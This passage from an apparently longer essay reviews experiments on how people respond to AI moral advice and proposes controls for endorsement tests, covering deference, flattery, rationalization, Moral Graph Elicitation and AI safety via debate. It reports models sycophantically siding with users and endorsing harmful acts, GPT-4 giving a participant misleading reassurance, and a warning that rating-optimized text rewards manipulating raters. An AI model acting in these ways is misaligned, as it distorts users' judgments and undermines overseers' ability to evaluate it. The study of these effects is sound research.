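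Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, ran three experiments in the UK to find out whether people respond to an AI's reasons or only to its recommendation. In the first, 189 people read six everyday dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice written by GPT-4o. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds that it would fetch $300 online. The advice each person read either always favored self-interest or always favored the other person. The researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to "Frederick Shields", an invented philosopher with a doctorate.

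People then used a 100-point scale, from the selfish option to the altruistic one, to mark what should be done. Selfish advice moved their answers about 13 points toward the selfish end, compared with altruistic advice. They rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT, but the name attached to the advice made no detectable difference to how far it moved them. In a 2026 dissertation, Wolff likewise found no meaningful difference in persuasiveness between AI and human advisers across four studies.

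In the second experiment, 490 people first chatted with GPT-4o under the name AdviceAI. The researchers had instructed it to give half of them useless advice. Someone who asked about lazy teammates received a suggestion to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep three kinds of potted plants. People rated the useless adviser 71 points lower than the useful one on a 100-point scale. Everyone then read advice on a dilemma they had already judged. It was presented as coming from the adviser they had chatted with, but it was the competent advice from the first experiment. It changed people's answers about as much when they thought it came from the useless adviser as when they thought it came from the useful one.

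So if people defer, it doesn't seem to be because they trust the adviser. A defender of endorsement tests might welcome this as a sign that people respond to the content of the advice, though advice can also persuade by looking competent, without anyone weighing its reasons. The third experiment tested this with 663 people. AdviceAI was useful throughout, and always recommended the selfish option in the final dilemma. One group read the recommendation with good reasons, such as that the uncle would understand a smart financial decision. A second group read it followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma, which made it about as long but added no reasons. A third group read it with absurd reasons, including that laptops are known to become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

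The groups given good reasons and no reasons moved toward the selfish option by 8.4 points on average, with no significant difference between them. The group given absurd reasons moved 6.9 points away from it. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this backfire and advise caution about it. They conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and then go along with it. Yet people who read good reasons were more likely than those who read none to say that the reasons had made them rethink.

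### What the missing difference can show

The experiment was too small to establish that good reasons have no effect. The no-reasons group moved 6.9 points and the two groups together averaged 8.4, so the group with good reasons must have moved about 9.9, or 3 points more. The published statistics imply a standard error of about 2.1 for this difference, which gives a 95 percent interval of roughly −1 to 7 points. Good reasons may therefore have added nothing to the effect of the bare recommendation or doubled it.

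Even the "no reasons" advice restated both prices, and anyone who reads that the laptop could sell for $300 instead of $200 can work out the case for selling it online. The good reasons mostly spelled out what people already knew. Reasons may matter more for a new value distinction, because many raters would never think of the widower's dependence until someone mentioned it.

Even if the two groups had moved by the same amount, they might have done so in different ways, because someone who follows a recommendation given without reasons might weigh the reasons if she gets them. So the experiment doesn't show how many people deferred when good reasons were available. It does show that a 7-point shift can occur without an argument, so a tester can't assume that the argument produced the agreement.

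People's responses to the absurd reasons show that they pay enough attention to notice nonsense. This is only a little reassuring, because a model explaining a worse distinction would hardly ever give a reason as absurd as sentient laptops, and an argument that seemed good enough would get past them.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl report a firmer result in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025; published in a journal in 2026 as *Justification optional*). They asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five others. Before answering, everyone read advice, with or without an argument, from ChatGPT or an unnamed "moral advisor". The table gives the percentage who then approved of pushing.

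| Adviser and form of advice | Advice was to push | Advice was not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70 | 27 |
| ChatGPT, without one | 77 | 23 |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75 | 18 |
| Moral advisor, without one | 78 | 19 |

Averaged over the two advisers, the gap between people given opposite advice was 50 percentage points when the advice came with arguments and 56.5 when it didn't. By the usual approximation, the arguments could have widened the gap by about 3 points at most. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find such dilemmas so unpleasant that they accept any way out. If so, the result may not apply to the case of the two neighbors, since scoring a neighbor's kindness isn't very distressing. The arguments were also only a few sentences long and came from the December 2022 version of ChatGPT.

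A smaller experiment had the opposite result. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, had people in Russia answer 18 dilemmas after hearing the answers of a supposed AI, which was really recordings in a synthetic voice. On 12 of them, the voice's answer went against common moral norms. People moved toward its answers 0.8 standard deviations more when it added a sentence or two of justification than when it gave only a verdict. The justified answers were about as influential as six actors who all gave the same answer. Each group had only about 40 people, and it is unclear why the result differs so much from the others.

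This result doesn't establish that people weighed the reasons either. The justifications used terms like "principle of double effect", and some participants said in interviews that the AI had moral knowledge built into it. One who had heard only verdicts, without justifications, thought the AI had not yet been fully trained. The justifications may have increased deference by making the AI seem expert. A tester who finds that reasons raise agreement should also check whether learned-sounding sentences with no bearing on the case raise it too.

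### Who changes their mind

In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) studied which people yield when an AI argues against them. They asked 56 adults aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83 in Japan about the bridge case and a similar case in which pulling a switch diverts the trolley toward one person. Each participant then watched a recording of ChatGPT writing an argument against their answer. Afterward, 32 percent reversed their answer in the switch case and 37 percent in the bridge case.

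Older people reversed more often than younger people (39 versus 23 percent for the switch, and 41 versus 32 percent for the bridge), though the overall difference was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). In the bridge case, the older adults who reversed had scored lower on nearly every part of an intelligence test. But only 12 percent of the older group had ever used a language model, compared with 84 percent of the younger group, so unfamiliarity with the technology may matter more than age.

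General trust in AI did not predict who reversed their answer, which fits Landes and colleagues' finding that people follow advisers they rate poorly. People who found a dilemma difficult were more likely to reverse, as were people who lacked confidence in their first answer in the switch case. This could be deference, but an unsure person also has good reason to be open to an argument. Because nobody in the experiment received a verdict without an argument, the results fit both explanations, and Tamura and colleagues say they can't distinguish sensible updating from undue influence.

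A tester could ask raters how confident they are before giving them the explanation. She could then check whether the unsure ones accept decoys about as readily as refinements, just as the unsure students accepted GPT-4.5's wrong answers about as readily as its right ones.

The main check for deference is to give one group of raters the recommendation without the reasons. Suppose 50 percent of them accept the distinction about dependence, compared with 70 percent of those who hear the full explanation. The reasons then appear to add 20 points. The tester repeats the comparison with decoys to find out whether this is a good sign. If reasons raise acceptance of a typical decoy only from 50 to 55 percent, raters are responding to something that refinements have and decoys lack. If reasons add 20 points to the decoys too, they persuade people without helping them tell better distinctions from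 worse ones.

Another group could hear the considerations on both sides without learning which side the model favors. These raters have no recommendation to follow, so if far fewer of them agree with the model, that would suggest the others had been deferring to it. But the considerations on the other side could also have convinced these raters, so the tester needs a further group that hears both sides along with the model's verdict.

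### A distinction that excuses the listener

An explainer can flatter Ines by calling her perceptive, and a tester can easily find and delete such remarks. The distinction itself can also flatter listeners by excusing something they have done, which is harder to notice.

The Decoder describes someone who hung their trash on a tree in a park without trash cans and asked whether that was all right. The most popular human answer on the forum Reddit was that visitors to a park without cans are expected to take their trash home. GPT-4o instead praised the person's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had provided no cans. It had in effect distinguished ordinary littering from leaving trash where there is nowhere to put it. That distinction may have some merit, but the person who asked had an obvious motive to accept it.

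The distinction about dependence can please people in the same way. Suppose Tomas used to do his mother's grocery shopping, then taught her to order online and now sees her less often. The model's distinction implies that he did the kinder thing. Petra fills in her uncle's forms every month and has never shown him how, so the distinction implies that she has been less kind than she thought. If Tomas accepts the distinction and Petra rejects it, both may just be protecting their opinion of themselves.

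*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models excuse people and what effect this has. The researchers tested 11 models on everyday requests for advice, descriptions of harmful acts, and 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time on average, and they endorsed 47 percent of the harmful acts, which included forging a supervisor's signature.

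In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined being in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In a third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an approving or a disapproving model. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on seven-point scales when the AI approved than when it disapproved.

| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
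|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the warmth of the reply | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying whether the reply came from a human or an AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When writing to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent of people who had received a disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received an approving one. Neither a warmer tone nor the belief that a human had written the reply detectably changed people's judgments.

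Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral reply for comparison, because people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from the disapproving model making people feel guiltier. Nobody established who was in the right in the real conflicts, so the approving model may sometimes have been correct. The experiments show that approval affects how people judge their own conduct, but they don't show how often it leads people to a wrong judgment.

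People also liked the approving models better. They rated those models' replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and were 13 percent more willing to use the models again. They often called them "objective" or "fair". In an endorsement test, then, a rater may call an explanation fair because she enjoyed being told that she was right.

A similar pattern appears in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will distort a user's picture of reality, lead them to value judgments that are not authentically their own, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but rates were much higher when people discussed relationships and lifestyle. Anthropic's summary of the research describes AI's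 influence on such personal matters as helpful in the vast majority of cases.

Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential. This is a correlation, and the measure covers the risk of harm rather than actual harm. Still, it is a good reason not to choose among explanations of a distinction by how much raters like them.

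### Why a warning is not enough

A company might hope to deal with flattery by warning raters about it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take the participant's side. Some participants saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first only identified the chatbot as an AI, the second also warned that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third added a mention of harm to relationships and well-being.

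The banner that only identified the chatbot as an AI had no detectable effect. The two stronger banners lowered people's trust in the chatbot, belief in its objectivity and willingness to use it again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But these banners did not significantly reduce people's conviction that they had been in the right or increase their willingness to make amends.

A small benefit remains possible, because the 95 percent intervals allow for a reduction of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in people's belief that they were in the right. That is slightly more than the 0.15 that the researchers had set as the smallest effect of interest. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a general warning may fail because people doubt that it applies to them, or because feeling understood influences them in a way that a warning doesn't counteract. In either case, a rater who says she distrusts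 the model may still have accepted what it told her.

Instead of warning raters, a tester can vary whether the distinction flatters them. Before hearing the explanation, each rater describes a time they kept doing something for someone and a time they taught someone to do it alone. The tester then randomly chooses which one the model uses as its example. Tomas might hear that teaching his mother was the kinder choice, or that he should stop packing his teenage son's lunch. The distinction and the reasons for it stay the same, but the first version flatters him, and he has to accept criticism to agree with the second.

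Suppose 78 percent of people accept the distinction when it favors them and 52 percent accept it when it counts against them. Neither figure is the true rate at which people would endorse it on reflection, because some may reject a good distinction out of hurt pride. But if 75 percent accept the decoy distinctions that favor them and only 30 percent accept the ones that don't, the likelihood ratio for a single rater's acceptance is 78/75, or 1.04, in the favorable case and 52/30, or 1.73, in the unfavorable one. The tester should then rely on the version that counts against the listener.

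Simply comparing people like Tomas with people like Petra would be less reliable. Tomas may have taught his mother to shop online because he already thought dependence was bad for her, in which case his agreement with the model would have nothing to do with being excused. Choosing the example at random avoids this problem.

The wording of an explanation can also reveal flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that approving replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often than disapproving ones. A tester should be suspicious of an explanation that describes how much freedom Tomas has given his mother but doesn't consider whether she misses his visits, even if every sentence in it is true.

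### Reasons that come after the verdict

Ines will probably be able to give a reason for agreeing, even if she agreed because of flattery or because the model sounded sure of itself. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that people often reach moral judgments by intuition and look for reasons afterward. Krügel and colleagues see a sign of this in their results. Among the people who followed the advice about the bridge, those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated it as more plausible than those who thought the same advice came from a moral advisor (4.31 against 3.79 on a scale from 0 to 6, when it included an argument). Krügel and colleagues suggest that people could not justify following a chatbot by appealing to its moral authority, so they credited its argument instead. People may also have expected less of a chatbot and been pleasantly surprised.

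Stronger evidence comes from experiments on *choice blindness*, people's failure to notice when someone swaps their answer for a different one. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people in Sweden how far they agreed with 12 moral statements, some about general principles and others about issues in the news. When people turned the page, a strip carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed another strip, on which two of the statements now meant the opposite. The ratings stayed in place, so someone who had agreed that the government should be *forbidden* to monitor internet traffic on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that it should be *permitted* to.

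The researchers then asked people to read some of the statements aloud and explain their ratings. Of the 160 people, 69 percent accepted at least one of the two reversed statements as their own view. More than half argued clearly for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier. Their arguments were often coherent, but they could not have been the reasons for the original answers.

This doesn't mean that people have no moral views. Many participants noticed a change, and some of the others may not have cared much about the issue. Participants were also being fairly reasonable if they trusted a rating in their own handwriting over their memory. But a tester who reads a good argument from Ines can't infer that it led her to her score.

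Later work suggests that giving reasons for a view can itself change a person's mind. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Hall, Johansson and two colleagues reversed some of the participants' answers about political issues. They asked some participants only to confirm the altered answers and others to give reasons for them as well. Participants corrected about half of the alterations. When they rated the same issues again, later in the session and a week afterward, both groups had shifted toward the false answers, but those who had given reasons had shifted considerably more. Two experiments, with 140 and 232 people, had the same result.

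Many endorsement tests would ask raters to explain their view before giving a final score, to make them think harder. These experiments suggest that doing so could entrench whatever view the rater holds at that moment, including one that flattery produced. A tester can check this by having a random half of the raters give the final score before explaining it. If those who explain first agree more often with both refinements and decoys, asking for reasons is creating agreement.

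### Whether a reason found afterward still counts

Expertise may offer little protection against rationalization, because someone who is good at constructing arguments can construct them for a conclusion she favors for a bad reason. In *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (2017), Eric Schwitzgebel and Jonathan Ellis describe how this happens. Something that has little bearing on whether a conclusion is true, such as self-interest, first makes a person favor it, and that preference then biases how she looks for and judges arguments. They argue that rationalization is probably common among professional philosophers too. Their evidence includes experiments in which the order of the cases affected which principles philosophers endorsed.

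But a reason can be sound even if a person finds it after she already holds the belief. A mathematician may believe a theorem because it is beautiful and only later find a valid proof. In *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020), the psychologist Fiery Cushman argues that inventing reasons after the fact can itself be useful. Much human behavior comes from instincts, habits and social norms, which often contain useful information that people have never put into words. When people invent reasons that would make sense of their behavior, they can turn some of that information into beliefs they can reason with. A nurse who has always knocked before entering a patient's room might ask herself why and come to understand privacy better.

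Cushman's defense is strongest when whatever produced the judgment was somewhat reliable. The nurse's habit may reflect long experience of what patients mind. But a compliment about Ines's perceptiveness contains no information about kindness, so the reasons she invents to fit it aren't based on anything reliable, though they may still happen to be good.

A tester can respond to this by assessing the reason separately from the agreement. Ines's point about the dignity of managing one's own money deserves consideration even if she was flattered first. Her agreement adds little, because she might have found an equally good reason for the opposite view if the compliment had encouraged it. The tester can present her point to new raters without any flattery, alongside the best reason anyone gave for a decoy. If they accept the model's distinction and reject the decoy, their agreement is worth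 counting as evidence.

To find out whether a rater's score depends on the reason she gives, the tester can change the story so that the reason no longer applies. Suppose Ines justifies a low score by saying that the widower would be stuck if his neighbor moved away. The tester then adds that the neighbor has arranged for the bank to take over the bills if she ever leaves. If Ines raises her score, the reason probably affected it. If she keeps the same score and offers another reason, and does so again when that one is removed too, she may be defending a score that depends on none of them. A single replacement proves little, since people often have several reasons. Testing whether raters understand the distinction is a different check, because people who understand it perfectly can still rationalize.

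The tester can also use the method of the choice-blindness experiments. At the end of the session, she returns the raters' answers, some with the two neighbors' scores switched, and asks for explanations. Judges who don't know which answers she switched then rate all the explanations. If the explanations for switched scores are as good as the others, a good explanation isn't evidence that a rater weighed the reasons before agreeing. Because defending a false answer can change a person's view, she should record the real scores before the switch and reveal it immediately after the raters give their explanations.

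| Source of agreement | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | A bare recommendation wins nearly as much agreement as the full explanation | A group that hears no reasons, for refinements and decoys |
| Deference | Agreement falls when raters don't know which side the model favors | Both sides' reasons, with and without the model's verdict |
| Flattery | Raters agree more when the distinction excuses their own conduct | A randomly chosen example that either favors the rater or counts against them |
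| Rationalization | The score stays the same when the stated reason no longer applies | A changed story that removes the reason |
| Rationalization | Raters defend answers they never gave as well as their real ones | Switched answers at the end, followed at once by the truth |

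## Choosing how the distinction is explained and who argues against it

Most of these checks change a sentence or an example in the explanation. The tester also has to decide who gives the explanation, what form it takes and whether anyone argues against the distinction. The model can explain its own distinction, or a person with no stake in the result can. Raters can also read a story about someone who came to accept the distinction, or follow a debate between two models.

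### A single explainer

Letting the model explain its own distinction takes little effort, and it resembles how people would meet the distinction in ordinary use. But if the model leaves something out, nobody else supplies it, and the listener may not notice which side the model is favoring. Teng and colleagues instructed their chatbot to restate the event neutrally, ask for the reasons behind the person's rating and then offer a few considerations from the side it had to favor. The chatbot invited people to adjust their rating slightly, but its instructions forbade it to tell anyone to raise or lower a rating.

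Starting with an accurate view gives people limited protection against one-sided advice. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people with either mainstream or skeptical views on COVID-19 judge factual claims. When a single AI adviser argued against the mainstream group's initial beliefs, the group's accuracy fell from 65.5 to 52.6 percent. Their confidence in answers that were wrong both before and after the advice rose by 20 percent, about twice as much as after a debate.

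A human explainer with no stake in what the raters decide has less reason to look for the most persuasive argument. To ensure she has no stake, the company should choose someone who did not help develop the model, pay her the same whatever the raters decide, and not tell her which distinctions are decoys. Landes and colleagues found that the name attached to advice hardly changed its effect, so any benefit probably comes from how she selects and words the reasons, not from extra trust in her.

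She may still mislead the raters. If the model briefs her, she passes on the model's choice of arguments in a more neutral voice. If she prepares alone, she may miss the best reason for an unfamiliar distinction, and the raters may then reject a refinement they would otherwise have endorsed. She may also have strong feelings about dependence because she once cared for a parent. It seems safer for advocates of each side to write the arguments, and for her to read them out and answer questions about the facts of the story.

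### Stories about becoming wiser

Moral Graph Elicitation is the fullest trial so far of asking people whether a change in someone's values is an improvement. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried it with 500 Americans representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation. They wanted to find values for training an AI rather than to judge a model's concept, but the central step is the same as in an endorsement test. A model presents a change in values, and people say whether it is an improvement.

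Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent asks how to deal with a ten-year-old who won't do his homework. In the third, someone asks which weapons the January 6 rioters used.

Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a set of things that a person pays attention to when choosing and cares about for their own sake. Someone picking a restaurant to catch up with an old friend may check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation, but she values only the intimacy for its own sake. One value is *wiser* than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other one there. This can happen because the new value clarifies what was important about the old one, or because it balances the old one with other things that matter.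 This definition of *wiser* draws on Taylor's idea of judging the step from one view to the next.

The mention of context is useful for the two neighbors. Suppose a helper used to aim at getting people's problems solved and now aims at leaving them able to manage alone. She might no longer need the old aim with a widower who can learn online banking, since the new one also gets the bills paid, but she would still need it with a man who has dementia. So the new value could be wiser in one context and not in the other, and a single yes-or-no question about dependence would not show this.

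GPT-4 interviewed the participants to find their values. When someone replied with a rule or a slogan, it asked what good thing the rule protected, or asked for a story from the person's own life or about someone they admired. It then wrote a *values card* with a title, a one-sentence summary and a short list of things to attend to. According to Klingefjord and colleagues, 97 percent of participants ended up with a card.

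One published interview shows how a model can change a person's view while writing it down. The participant began by calling abortion murder, and GPT-4 wrote a card titled "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT would help users keep to their religious beliefs. She accepted it only for Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. GPT-4 told her that the card would not guide conversations with all users. She still refused, but when asked again she agreed, "but only with fellow Christians". GPT-4 then thanked her for submitting her value, although the only card in the transcript does not include that restriction. The reassurance was also misleading, because the project aimed to combine everyone's cards into a guide for training a model.

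Next, GPT-4 grouped cards that might be more or less wise versions of each other and wrote stories about people moving between them. It first stated what both values were "really about", then what the person had come to understand about the old value, and then how each item on the old card had changed. In one story, the narrator used to believe in discipline and felt exhausted. After a chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy reading, the narrator realized that curiosity is a more enjoyable way to grow and achieve.

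Each participant read three such stories and voted on whether the person had become wiser. When most voters said yes, the move became an *edge* of the moral graph, an arrow from the old value to the wiser one. The final graph had 85 values and 100 edges. Klingefjord and colleagues found the winning values with PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages. It gives a value more credit when the arrows pointing to it come from values that also rank high.

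About 89 percent of participants said the process represented them well, and 75 percent gained respect for the others. The graph contained only one small cycle, in which the arrows led from one value through others and back to the first.

### Whether a reversed story would have won too

The trial has a serious weakness as a test of which values are wiser, because GPT-4 was instructed to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the trial, voters could call a change a loss of wisdom, and disagreement about direction eliminated only 2 of the 71 edges with enough votes to consider. But they judged each change from a story that gave reasons for making it and none against.

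It is easy to write such stories in both directions. Suppose one group of raters reads this:

> I used to pay my neighbor's bills every month. Then I spent three weeks in the hospital and came home to find his electricity cut off. I saw that what I had wanted all along was for him to be all right, so I taught him to pay the bills himself.

Another group reads this:

> I used to teach people to manage without me. Then I ran into a widower I had taught, and he said I was the last person who had sat at his table. I saw that what I had wanted all along was for him to be all right, so now I visit him every month.

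If most people in both groups say that the narrator became wiser, their votes can't show which kind of help is kinder. The 2024 paper reports no such control in its limitations section or appendices. The earlier report calls the two eliminated edges "bidirectional", so the process may sometimes have produced stories in both directions, but the report does not compare how often each direction won.

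Such a control would be unusually informative because the tester wouldn't need to know in advance which value is wiser. Suppose she writes a forward and a reversed story for each of 100 pairs of values and shows them to different people. A majority favors the forward story for 95 pairs and the reversed story for 60, so majorities favor both stories for at least 55 pairs (95 + 60 − 100). A move and its reverse can't both be gains in the same context, so for more than half of the pairs, a majority vote doesn't show that the move is a gain. If majorities favored the reversed story for only 10 pairs, voters would clearly be responding to something besides the storytelling.

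The single cycle is weaker evidence than it seems. If GPT-4 ranked the values consistently and always wrote stories in that direction, people who said yes to every story would produce no cycles. The graph also had few loops that could become cycles. If every edge joins a different pair, 85 values and 100 edges may contain as few as 16 independent loops, ignoring direction. If the directions were random, a loop of three values would be a cycle one time in four and a loop of four one time in eight, so the graph might have only two to four cycles. Each edge also received few votes, since 500 people with three stories each cast at most 1,500 votes, an average of 15 per edge.

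The 89 percent figure for fairness also needs care, because Klingefjord and colleagues describe it in three ways. In the abstract, it is the share of participants who thought the graph was fair. In the main text, participants saw their own value between a wiser and a less wise one, and said whether its position was fair. In an appendix, it is the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the wiser one ahead of their own. Only the last would be endorsement in the sense that matters here, because someone can think a vote treated her value fairly and still prefer it to the value that won.

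Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that their method is susceptible to model bias because GPT-4 writes the stories, and they say more work is needed to find out how far "a convincing story" can sway people. They suggest replacing the invented stories with real changes that users describe in conversation. That would help only if they also collected changes in the opposite direction, since some people do go from teaching to visiting. The Meaning Alignment Institute sets a stricter condition for using the method with a superhuman AI. The AI must be unable to produce moral reasoning that "sounds good" for arbitrary changes, which is what a reversed story tests.

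Readers of the announcement, *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, raised similar points. One asked how the results would change if the process were altered in sensible ways, and warned that heavily optimizing text for ratings would give a model an incentive to manipulate the people rating it. Later work has focused on using the method. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) presents it as a way to get behind slogans such as "pro-life" to the criteria people choose by. In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord describes a $5,550 grant to generate synthetic data for fine-tuning an open-source model. Even if a model trained this way were very good, that would not show whether the voters had followed the values or the stories.

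### Why refuting a falsehood might be easier than defending it

In a debate, an opponent has a reason to point out what the explainer leaves out. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two AIs to argue for different answers to a question in short, alternating statements. A human then decides which AI said the most true and useful things, and that AI wins while the other loses. Their central claim is that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

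They illustrate why with a counting problem. Suppose Alice gives a false figure for the number of primes below about a million. Bob can show that it's false without proving the right figure. He asks her for the count in each half of the range, and since her total is false, at least one of those counts must be false too. He points to a false one, and she has to divide that half again. After about 20 rounds, they are arguing about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check herself.

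The Future of Life Institute podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019) connects this to reflective equilibrium. Irving presents debate as a practical substitute for what a person would conclude after thinking for a very long time and considering every counterargument. The debaters pick out the most important arguments, and the judge follows them to "some ground fact" she can look up.

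One rule of the original game does not suit an endorsement test. A debater who changes her answer loses, so if Alice recommends Alaska for a vacation, Bob counters with Bali and Alice switches to Hawaii, Bob wins even if Hawaii is the best of the three. The rule makes sense for training AIs to start with their best answer. But a value distinction often needs amending, for example by limiting it to people who are able and willing to learn. A tester should let a debater amend it openly and then ask the raters about the amended version.

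### What happens when people judge debates

Early experiments with debate gave mixed results, which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarize in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judges could not. They also found that making the debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy. Without a hidden text, judges did not consistently do better with a debate than by answering directly.

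Carro and colleagues ran experiments without a hidden text, in which 507 people judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after they read a debate. It went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent after they talked with a single adviser, which argued for either the true claim or the false one.

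The comparison favors debate, but the debate group happened to start lower, and the 9-point difference in final accuracy could be due to chance. The improvement was also modest. If judges choose correctly 57.6 percent of the time whichever side is true, one judge's verdict for a claim has a likelihood ratio of 57.6/42.4, or 1.36, which would raise the claim's probability from 0.3 to 0.37. Replacing the human judges with weaker models isn't a safe way to save money, because debate brought no comparable gain for most of the models tested and sometimes lowered accuracy.

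People may also respond to how a debater argues. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most debates, one side used a misleading style, such as extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or heavy reliance on the first information given. This moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it accused the right person. The researchers had kept only manipulations that swayed at least one language model, so typical jargon might have a smaller effect. Only 30 percent of participants correctly identified the side using the misleading style, and those who did were less likely to choose it.

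Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the true culprit spoke first, and 41 percent when it spoke second. So they chose the first speaker 63 percent of the time when that speaker was right and 59 percent when that speaker was wrong. There were only four stories, each with a fixed order, so the particular suspects may explain part of this difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that judges might do better with a checklist covering the evidence, the logic and the answers to counterarguments, though they did not test one.

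### Debating a question with no answer key

All of these questions had correct answers. The earlier paper *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) used 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. The researchers first asked four models for their own views, several times and in different wordings, and dropped every question on which any model's answer changed with the wording. The models then debated each other, and Claude 3.5 Haiku decided which one won.

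The models won more often when they argued for what they already believed. The researchers take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but a model is lying in this sense only if it argues against its own view. A model with a sincerely held but bad concept of kindness would have the same advantage, so a win for the line about dependence may show only which side was sincere.

The judge chose the same side of a question about 85 percent of the time, whoever was debating. Its own opinions may have decided many of the verdicts, or one side may have had better arguments. When the debaters took turns, it favored the second speaker, whereas the human judges of the detective stories favored the first. A tester can't assume she knows which speaking position helps, so she should have each model argue both sides and vary the order. The experiment didn't measure how debates affect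 human judges of moral questions.

Whether refutation is easier than defense therefore depends on which part of the dispute the debaters have reached. Much of the argument about the two neighbors concerns things that people can check. If the model's case depends on the bills piling up in the spring, an opponent can point out that the bank would take them over. If the model leaves out the widower's loneliness, the opponent can mention it, even when every sentence in the model's case is true. The opponent can also expose an inconsistency by bringing up the man with dementia. Hardly anyone will mark down his neighbor, and a judgment that firm can serve as a counterexample, like the single number in the dispute about primes.

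But both sides may agree on all the facts and on the case of the man with dementia, and still disagree about whether self-reliance is part of what makes help kind or a separate good. Neither side has then said anything false about the widower, and dividing the question further may only repeat the disagreement about a smaller case. In that situation there is no reason to expect the raters to choose the better concept. They may side with the more eloquent debater, or with the one whose view they already held.

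| Format | Main advantage | Main weakness | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model explains alone | Cheap and close to ordinary use | Nobody supplies what it omits | Decoys explained by the same model |
| A person with no stake explains | Less reason to select winning arguments | She may repeat the model's selection or miss its best reason | Material written by advocates for both sides |
| A story of someone changing their mind | Makes an unfamiliar value easy to picture | The plot can present either direction as a gain | A reversed story for other raters |
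| Two models debate | An opponent can expose omissions and inconsistencies | Style, order and sincerity can decide the result | Swapped sides and speaking order |

A combination of methods seems best. Two models would write the opposing arguments, a person with no stake in the outcome would read them to the raters, and stories would give the raters examples to judge, without a narrator saying what he has learned.

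### A script for the two neighbors

Before the reading, raters score both neighbors and write down their reasons. The reader then describes the two stories and mentions that the widower is able and willing to learn, so that nobody has to guess. She doesn't tell the raters which view the model holds. Both writers have instructions to use only accurate claims, and a checker looks for important omissions as well as errors. The case for the distinction might read:

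> Both neighbors got the widower's bills paid, and both cared about him. But if the neighbor who pays the bills moves away or falls ill in the spring, he will be back where he was when his wife died. The neighbor who taught him also gave up several afternoons, and he no longer has to wait for her help. Kind help means caring about the person's good, and his good includes being able to run his own affairs again. When someone is able and willing to learn, help that leaves them dependent is less caring.

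The case against has exactly the same number of words, so neither side gains from length:

> Kindness is concern for someone and the relief it brings. Being able to manage alone is also good, but it is separate from kindness, and confusing the two gives lower marks to people who deserve higher ones. The neighbor who comes every month has taken on a duty with no end date, and for a man who has lost his wife, her visit may matter more than the bills. Nobody thinks a father is less kind because his family relies on his cooking. It is fair to mark the neighbor down if she failed to ask what the widower wanted, but not because he needs her.

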